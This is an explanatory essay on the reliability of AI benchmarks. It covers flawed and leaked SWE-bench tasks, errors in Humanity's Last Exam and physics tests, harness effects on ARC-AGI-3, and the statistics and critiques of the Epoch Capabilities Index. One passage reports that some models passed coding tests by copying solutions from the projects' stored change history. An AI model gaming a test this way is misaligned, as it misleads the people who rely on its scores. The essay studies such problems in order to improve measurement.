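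In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the model could not have known. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so a good fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

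The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug as described but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would therefore have scored roughly 84%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that, so the slowdown was poor evidence that AI programming had stopped improving.

Some models met the hidden requirements anyway, because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that wasn't in the task description. The model's private reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The projects, bug reports and fixes are all public, so a model trained on the web has probably seen many of them.

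To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, and nobody can tell from the total score how large either effect is. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

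OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a test in that condition. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that a model can pass them with an incomplete fix. Another 23% to 25% of the tasks have overly strict tests or bad instructions, so a model that did only what it was told should score at most about 77%. Good guesses may explain some of the excess. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark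 after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes.

### Humanity's Last Exam

One way to avoid leaked answers is to have experts write new questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, did this for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, calls it "the last academic exam of its kind for AI". According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organizers also removed questions that models could answer by searching the web.

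*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test on which the leading models at the time answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, according to Scale AI. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 74.2% with tools. The tools probably account for part of the rise, but it is still very large for less than two years.

Scores started low partly because of how the organizers chose the questions. They tried each submission on the leading models of the time and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. A test made this way starts with low scores almost regardless of how capable the models are.

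This kind of filter also concentrates mistakes. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, and the question stays in. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter throws out 760 good questions and keeps the other 190 and all 50 bad ones. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%, and human reviewers have to find them among questions that are hard even for specialists.

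Audits suggest that the reviewers missed many faulty questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined closely had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A broader audit, HLE-Verified, covered all 2,500 questions. According to *ATLAS* (2026), 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain. Many of the revisions must have been minor, though, because otherwise a model could have scored 74% only by learning the wrong answers.

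The exam may also be less informative about the best models than its size suggests. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analyzed 29 models' answers to the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions. The exam has eight subject categories, but the models' results mostly reflected a single general ability. The questions also seemed to have limited ability to distinguish between the strongest models.

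*Nature* published the exam in January 2026 under a title that drops the word "last", *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Its makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HLE-Diamond among the nine tests in the company's overall index, and in October 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. This score can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the original exam, because both the model and the questions are different.

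### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

*TheoPhysEval*, a much smaller and more careful test than HLE, also had errors, so prize money and the number of contributors may not fully explain the errors in HLE. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked leading theoretical physicists for the hardest problems they could think of in their own areas. The contributors had to know the answer, which had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the published literature.

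Chandra and colleagues collected 50 problems, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one in about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the setting, for example from five dimensions of spacetime to four. This was fairly easy for them, but anyone else would have to find the paper, understand it and rebuild the calculation. The team kept problems that AI could solve. Discarding them would have left a larger share of problems with mistakes. They asked the models for numerical answers because the same formula can be written in many ways and a grader might not recognize all of them.

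GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the contributors, the contributors' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's.

Bias from seeing the model's answers is unlikely to explain much of the experts' agreement with them, since the contributors could point to specific errors in their own work, and two calculations rarely reach the same unguessable number by chance. Even the one problem that Astra failed is debatable, because no other model solved it and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

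The test was therefore close to saturated when it appeared. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and with only 50 problems and one run per model, the gap of three could easily be chance. The test still separates weaker models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 34, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27. Another physics test from the same month was also close to saturated at release. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) introduces 75 problems in quantum field theory, ranging from graduate to research level. The strongest of the 39 models it covers score above 95%.

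Unpublished questions can leak too. Some TheoPhysEval contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a problem leaked that way. They also tested the models without web access, and Astra still solved 46 problems, several of which depend on formulas from particular papers. They conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. A physicist should know the literature, and knowing it is quite different from memorizing the answers to a test, but the difference gets smaller when many of the problems are variations on published calculations.

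Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for such errors in six existing physics benchmarks. They had faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale, check questions in their own subfields. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 were in the question or the official answer and 95 were in the grading. The other 19, or 6%, were mistakes by the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

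After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of HLE rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The auditors looked only at questions that the model had failed in an earlier run, and they removed 86 of the 202 questions as flawed. Removing 86 failures would raise a score of 47% to around 80% even if the model's other answers stayed the same. The new score is only as reliable as the auditors' judgment of those 86 questions, and any flawed questions that the model had passed are still in the test.

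Their results on two other benchmarks are more convincing. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics, the auditors examined every question, whether or not the model had passed it. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a set of 70 research-level problems, Artificial Analysis had published a score of 32.3% for Sol. The auditors worked out their own solutions to 56 of the problems, without changing the wording, and Sol scored 82.6% against those solutions. Most of that gap must come from how the two groups graded the answers, although the 14 missing problems could be harder than the rest.

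Ansari and colleagues left those 14 out because they didn't have enough experts in the right subfields.

### Why harder questions are hard to get

If models can answer all the questions on a test, researchers can write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this becomes much more difficult near the level of human experts.

In a simple model, a question's usefulness for telling the best AI systems apart is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best systems. φ is largest when difficulty and ability match, and it shrinks as the gap between them grows, because a question can't distinguish between systems if they all get it right or all get it wrong. The number z runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far the question has leaked or developers have trained their systems for it. A fully leaked question has z = 1 and is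 useless at any difficulty.

As AI systems improve, more of a test's questions become too easy to tell them apart. If only 100 of an exam's 2,500 questions still separate the best systems, the ranking of those systems is as noisy as one from a 100-question test. It is also especially sensitive to mistakes in the answer key, because the hardest questions are the most likely to have wrong official answers.

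Esposito and Zhang think very few people can write replacements. A good question-writer needs to know a subject at its frontier, settle on an answer that other experts will accept, and understand how AI systems tend to fail. Hiring ten thousand people with less expertise would mostly produce more questions of medium difficulty. They therefore assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster as its difficulty increases.

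Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. They use pay data from micro1, a company that hires professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance to train and evaluate AI systems. These professionals earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Harder work therefore pays better on that platform, but the data don't measure the cost of writing a question that the best model can't answer, or how quickly that cost is growing. The TheoPhysEval contributors found a fairly cheap way to produce new problems by changing the settings of their own calculations, although most of these problems were still too easy for Astra.

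There is better evidence that checking a test now takes a lot of expert work. Three engineers per task weren't enough to make SWE-bench Verified reliable, and OpenAI needed at least six per task to identify its flaws. The Yale audit needed a specialist for each subfield of physics. AI can do some of this work. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, agents helped flag 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. The agents and engineers mostly agreed about what the problems were. OpenAI says such flaws are easier to find than they were a short time ago because models can inspect many tasks in detail.

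If examiners use a strong model to proofread the answer key and recheck only the questions where it disagrees, they will correct the errors that lower its score and leave the errors it shares. The more they rely on the model to determine which answers are right, the less useful the test is for finding the model's own mistakes.

A carefully written test can measure progress somewhat beyond what any one expert could do in an exam, up to the combined knowledge of its writers. No physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the TheoPhysEval problems, so a model can outperform every contributor across the whole test and still have room to improve. A writer who has spent a year on a calculation can also ask about it and expect other experts to struggle. To measure further progress, the writers would need answers that none of them has, unless they use problems whose solutions a computer can check.

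Much of an expert's work also doesn't involve questions with known answers. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to choose a theory, decide what to ask about it and turn that into a calculation before there is anything to solve. In their experience, AI agents have poor taste in problems and aren't good at switching to a more tractable question when they get stuck. But they admit they can't quantify this, and other physicists may have had different experiences. A model could get much better at choosing problems without scoring any higher on their test.

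### ARC-AGI-3 and the role of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 didn't need experts to write its questions, because it consists of puzzle games that members of the public can solve. AI scores on it reached their ceiling even faster, within about six months of its launch.

Here the scoring rule sets the limit, because a model that matches the human baseline on every level gets full marks. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The score can't reflect this, since even a model that needed only a tenth of the moves would get 100%. ARC Prize now finds that a model is usually about as efficient as a person once it has worked out the rules. It had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games.

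Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the harness. With OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six of its reasoning-effort settings, so the test barely separates them. In ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

The standard harness therefore still leaves room to measure improvement, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But Astra can evidently solve nearly all of the games when it keeps its earlier reasoning. Much of what the standard harness now measures may be how well a model takes notes, and a rise from 62.7% to 99% on that harness would be weak evidence that models had become better at learning unfamiliar games.

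## Putting different tests on one scale

When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers usually switch to a harder one. The new test separates the models again, but a score of 40% on it can't be compared with 95% on the old one. Researchers have also run most models on only some of the tests. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires a common scale, and the usual methods for building one come from chess ratings and school exams.

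### From chess ratings to test questions

Chess players have Elo ratings, which turn the results of games into numbers. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the formula for A's chance of winning (counting a draw as half a win) is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

The expected result depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings, whether they are beginners or grandmasters. A player who is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, and one who is 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time, which is odds of ten to one. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was a surprise.

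Elo is a rewritten form of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength and sets the odds that one player beats another equal to the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 6 beats a player of strength 2 three times out of four. Elo ratings are logarithms of these strengths, so doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points. As Lewis explains, Bradley-Terry strength is a ratio scale because a strength of zero means losing to everyone. Elo ratings have no such zero, so someone with half the world champion's rating isn't half as good at chess.

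Websites such as LMArena rate language models this way, by showing people two answers and asking which is better. This takes a lot of votes. Item response theory is a statistical method that gets similar ratings from ordinary tests by treating each question as an opponent. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest version, a person of ability X answers a question of difficulty Y correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(Y − X)), which is the Elo formula in different units. Solving a question that most good students get wrong is like beating a strong player. Examiners can use this method to compare students who took different tests.

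### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single capability score per model, estimated from results on many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Epoch and Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. Results on individual questions are often unavailable, so they treat a whole benchmark as one large question and use each model's average score. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

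score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. The slope, α, controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. It is steeper for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard tasks.

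Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the first in the series of puzzle tests that led to ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty but worse at separating those far from it.

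If the slope is 1, each score corresponds to the following distance between capability and difficulty:

| Score | Right answers per wrong answer | C − D |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 2 |
| 98% | 49 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |

Going from 98% to 99% counts as the same improvement as going from 50% to about 67%, because both roughly double the number of right answers per wrong answer. This is reasonable if the aim is to make fewer mistakes, since going from 98% to 99% halves them. But it also means that one bad question in a hundred can look like a large difference in capability. Epoch can lower the maximum score it assumes for a faulty benchmark, but only after someone finds out how faulty it is.

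Scores near the top also indicate capability less precisely, because the curve is flatter there. Under Epoch's assumptions about noise, a score of 99% indicates a model's capability about a fifth as precisely as a score of 50%. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for things like lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

### How models link old tests to new ones

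A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, because none of them is known in advance. Ho and colleagues start by giving every model the same capability and every benchmark the same difficulty and slope. The program then predicts the scores and adjusts these values to minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Neither version uses release dates or training computation, so neither assumes a steady upward trend in the results.

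The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

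For example, suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the older one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | not taken | 88% | 5 |

Q's 88% on the old test puts its capability at 2. Its 27% on the new test puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. R is 2 units above the new test's difficulty, so its capability is 5. We can now compare P and R, even though they have no test in common. The new test also extends the scale, because R would probably score about 99.3% on the old test, where it would be almost impossible to tell apart from a model at 6 or 7.

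Without Q, the new test's difficulty could be 3 or 30, and no statistical method could determine which. Errors in Q's results also carry over to the other estimates. If leaked answers had raised Q's score on the old test from 88% to 92%, the estimates for Q, the new test and R would all be 0.4 too high. Many models link the real benchmarks, so one bad score does less damage. Estimating the slopes also requires more than one shared model.

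Some links between tests are weak. In the late-2025 data that Epoch AI uses to illustrate the index, only five models have scores on both GSM8K, the school math test, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems. All five score at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the harder test. GPT-4, for example, scores 92% and 1%. Scores near the top or bottom of the curve reveal the least about capability, so the link between these two tests depends mostly on other tests of intermediate difficulty.

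Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". That is true when models reach the top of one benchmark and harder ones are available. But if the best model scored close to 100% on every benchmark, the data couldn't show whether its capability was just above the hardest one or far beyond it. On the newest and hardest tests, nearly all models score close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those tests are. Because the index only combines existing tests, it still depends on experts knowing how to write harder ones.

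### How fast the best models have improved

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on today's ECI scale. When they repeated the calculation 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, the median was 0.54 units a year, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual tests.

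A single number also predicts individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. But Claude models do better than expected on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images, while Google's Gemini models do better than expected on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly what the index measures. The second, which he named "Claudiness", is a tendency to be good at coding but poor at vision and math, which can't be seen in an overall score.

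Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had trained models to do well on the tests they advertise. They compared benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with those they had never reported. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also not reveal training that improved scores on both groups.

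Epoch AI has published values for the leading models up to the summer of 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
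| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, slightly more than the 11 points expected from the trend Ho and colleagues found. There is no sign of a plateau. But the intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap almost completely, so the index can't show which is better. Fable 5's interval is also nearly three times as wide as the one for GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. This is partly because Fable 5 is further from the fixed point at 150. A shortage of sufficiently hard tests may also contribute.

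### Estimating algorithmic progress

The index can also be used to estimate how much better training methods have become. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability depends on its training computation, F, as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compare models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, in each of three generations of Llama. The average k is 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units, or roughly nine ECI points. They then calculate b for other models and measure how quickly it has grown among the best ones.

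It grew by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability with about six times less computation each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). Aschenbrenner had assumed half an order of magnitude, or about three times. The two estimates are compatible, because the range that Ho and colleagues give runs from no improvement at all to a factor of 50. Most of this uncertainty is about k. The Llama 3.1 models seem to gain much less from extra computation than the older ones, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. This smaller gain implies a central estimate of 20 times.

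This is also some evidence for Aschenbrenner's premise that equal multiples of compute produce equal gains. Within each Llama family, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, even though the method for calculating capability scores doesn't use compute data. But each family has only four models, and even the largest is less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The linear relationship also depends on ECI points being equal in size, which is disputed.

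### Detecting an acceleration

When benchmarks saturate in quick succession, AI progress may be speeding up, or the tests may all have been about equally hard. An index that estimates the difficulty of each test should in principle distinguish between the two. Ho and colleagues fit two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models over time, estimating the date where the lines meet as part of the fit. They count it as an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

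Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. With a realistic amount of noise, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that didn't contain one, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. They therefore recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

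Applied to real models, the method finds that capability growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate is 1.95 times the old one, just below the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the same month and compares it with a 40% acceleration, in October 2024, in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

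The timing fits only loosely, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the bend in the index. The difference is bigger when the two kinds of model are compared directly, with the best reasoning models improving by 14 points a year and the best other models by six. The earlier trend also depends on very few models. In Epoch's current figures, the best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4 came out, while the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. If GPT-4 was a little less capable than the index suggests, progress before the bend was faster and the acceleration smaller.

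### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic uses an index of this kind to check whether its own progress is speeding up. It introduced the index in April in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks (Anthropic, 2026), and revised the wording a day later to distinguish the index from Epoch's public one. The internal version, now called the AECI, adds results from benchmarks that Anthropic hasn't released. This should help with saturation, because a company can write new tests without worrying that they will leak into other companies' training data.

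Mythos Preview was clearly above the earlier trend. *Overview*, an online summary of the card, puts the acceleration at 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where one places the bend in the trend. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by its human researchers rather than to AI doing the research. The company's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts the trend before Mythos at 13.6 AECI points a year, based on eight models, and Mythos 5.8 points above it, or about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7 was one point above that trend, within the margin of error.

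A single model above a line is weak evidence of a new trend, as the wide range of 1.86 to 4.3 suggests. But Opus 4.7 isn't evidence against an acceleration, because it was less capable than Mythos and so didn't advance the frontier. Outsiders can do little to check these results. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch, notes that Anthropic published the values only as a plot, so its author had to read the numbers off the image. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 in July still included a section on the AECI.

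### Lewis's argument against equal intervals

All these claims about pace assume that an ECI point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch's guide to the index says that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" whether it starts at 100 or 140. Gregory Lewis, whose August 2026 essay was mentioned in the first section, thinks the index can't support that assumption.

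His first premise is that the logistic curve, not the models, determines the size of the intervals. Going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% as two, because Epoch chose that curve. Intelligence tests have the same problem. Their makers traditionally rank people's scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

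Other curves fit the data about equally well. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which Ho and colleagues also tried, explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Going from 98% to 99% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 51% on the straight line, but the same as going from 50% to 67% on the logistic curve. Lewis admits that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, because most reasonable curves would put the models in similar positions. The choice matters more for comparisons between particular models, such as whether one release was a bigger step than the next.

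His second premise is that people design tests for the best models they have and the ones they expect soon. If AI progress slowed and test-makers responded with tests that detect smaller and smaller differences, scores on the latest tests could keep rising at the same rate as before. The ECI equation is supposed to correct for this by giving those tests steeper slopes. But the correction works only if the scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis finds this hard to believe. Without that assumption, the data show only which models are better, not by how much.

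The third premise concerns what happened in 2024. Lewis used Epoch's code to compare benchmarks from before 2024 with later ones, and found that the later ones have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, or about twice as steep without the penalty for extreme values. Many of the later benchmarks involve mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models are best at. He suggests that the meaning of "general capability" in the index shifted towards these skills just as models strong in them appeared.

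If models improve by three units a year at reasoning and one unit a year at recalling facts, and half the tests measure each skill, an overall score will rise by about two units a year. If test-makers then switch entirely to reasoning, the score will rise by three units a year. This looks like a 50% acceleration, although the models are improving at both skills as fast as before. The new tests would probably also have steeper slopes, because a test of reasoning alone is better at separating models that differ mainly in reasoning.

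Lewis concludes that the acceleration of 2024 may be an artefact of the tests, but says he hasn't shown this. The newer tests may really be better at telling models apart, in which case the equation has dealt with them correctly. Older tests may have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data are too good for them. He had to look up some of the release dates himself, and he didn't recalculate the index separately for old and new tests because he thought the remaining data would be too noisy.

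Lewis also argues that even an index with truly equal intervals would measure success at answering benchmark questions. He calls this "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because nobody knows how success on benchmarks translates into being good at mathematics or software engineering. Chess has less of this problem because winning games is most of what it means to be good at chess.

The estimated steps between models don't always match people's impressions. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was almost twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier one more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the improvement less noticeable, and that the estimates for older models are unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals never had to match anyone's impressions.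 Altman and Murati disagreed about the same step, which suggests that impressions aren't a very reliable standard.

### Cross-checks and replies

Epoch compared the index with three other measures. A version of the index based only on mathematics benchmarks showed an acceleration in 2024, and so did METR's task lengths, but scores on WeirdML alone didn't. Lewis thinks his explanation covers all three, because most of the mathematics tests are recent and have steep slopes, METR's task set also combines several collections, and WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope.

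The WeirdML result helps him most, because a fixed test can't show a bend caused by a change in the mix of tests. But it is only one benchmark, and progress may have sped up on other tasks. The two accelerations also support Epoch less than they seem to if the same trend in test design affected both. Because the original method has a false alarm rate of 38%, I would put more weight on AI's continued improvement than on the size of the bend.

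Lewis refers to Lizka Vaintrob, who had made a similar criticism of benchmarks in general. She compares a score to a reflection in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of true capability and compresses others. She doubts that combining many benchmarks removes the distortion, because the same fashions and incentives influence all of them. She suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may be worth only about three independent pieces of evidence. She prefers measures with natural units, such as how much faster people work with AI, or side-by-side comparisons of two models' outputs.

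In the comments on Lewis's essay, one reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. Another objected that linear progress on a scale like the ECI is the same as exponential progress in Bradley-Terry strength, so straight and exponential graphs of AI progress don't conflict. The objection is mathematically correct, since one scale is the logarithm of the other, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question of which scale, if either, is proportional to capability.

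A third reader pointed out that even temperature is less straightforward than Lewis implies. One degree matters far more to someone cooling a quantum computer to near absolute zero than to someone heating a room, yet physicists still find the Kelvin scale useful. This is a fair point, but physicists have a theory that explains why different thermometers should agree. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability, although Lewis doesn't rule one out.

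Some useful claims depend only on the order of the models, which stays the same however the scale is stretched. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model to pass that level, in March, so Moonshot was about four months behind on these benchmarks, though error in either model's estimate could change that gap. The order also shows whether the best models are still improving. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, and the lower end of Fable 5's interval is 159.3, so Fable 5 is almost certainly better at these tests, however much capability each point represents.

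## How human expert level is established

An ECI score of 150 does not show how GPT-5 compares with a chemist. To find out, researchers have to give chemists the same tests and decide which chemists to recruit, what to pay them, how long they get, what they may look up and how to combine their scores. Benchmark papers often do not report these decisions. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviews the papers behind 101 tests of whether models can interpret images. Only 49 include a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit.

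### The choices behind a baseline

The human baseline on a benchmark can vary by 50 points depending on who is tested. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human results on many benchmarks, lists two scores for MATH, a set of competition problems. One computer science PhD student scored 40%, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. A model that scores 60% is far above the first baseline and far below the second. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, online crowd workers scored 34.5%, not much better than guessing. The usual expert figure is 89.8%, but the exam's makers estimated it.

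Researchers also decide whose results to keep. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared thirty gastroenterologists with seven older language models on 67 questions, then excluded eight doctors who had answered fewer than 40% of them. The rule is sensible, but if those eight gave up because they found the cases hard, the remaining 22 make the baseline too high. But the models had the advantage of listing about five possible diagnoses per case, while the doctors listed 1.4.

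Pay affects how hard people try. Someone who earns the same for any answer has little reason to spend half an hour on a difficult question, so some researchers offer bonuses for correct answers. Scores also depend on how well people know the tools. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the human baseline of 72.4% comes from computer science students who didn't know the software, and people who use it every day would probably do better.

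The rule for combining people's scores can affect the human baseline as much as the choice of people. Suppose three experts each have an independent 65% chance of answering any question correctly. Their average score is 65%, but a majority vote scores 72%. If a question counts as solved whenever at least one expert gets it right, they score 96%. A model that scores 80% beats the average and the vote but falls well short of the 96%. Real experts tend to find the same questions hard, so combining their answers helps less than in this example. The first ARC-AGI test has a similar gap. Crowd workers averaged 77%, but the human score is 98% if a puzzle counts whenever at least two people on a panel solved some part of it within two attempts.

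*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they had. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. Esposito and Zhang would also require companies that use benchmark scores to show that they comply with regulations to disclose the credentials and pay of the people who wrote the hardest questions.

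### GPQA and its several expert scores

GPQA is the test behind many claims that models have reached PhD level. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that an intelligent outsider couldn't simply look up. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. So did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web for half an hour or more. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, the in-field experts scored 65% and the outsiders 34%. Guessing gives 25%.

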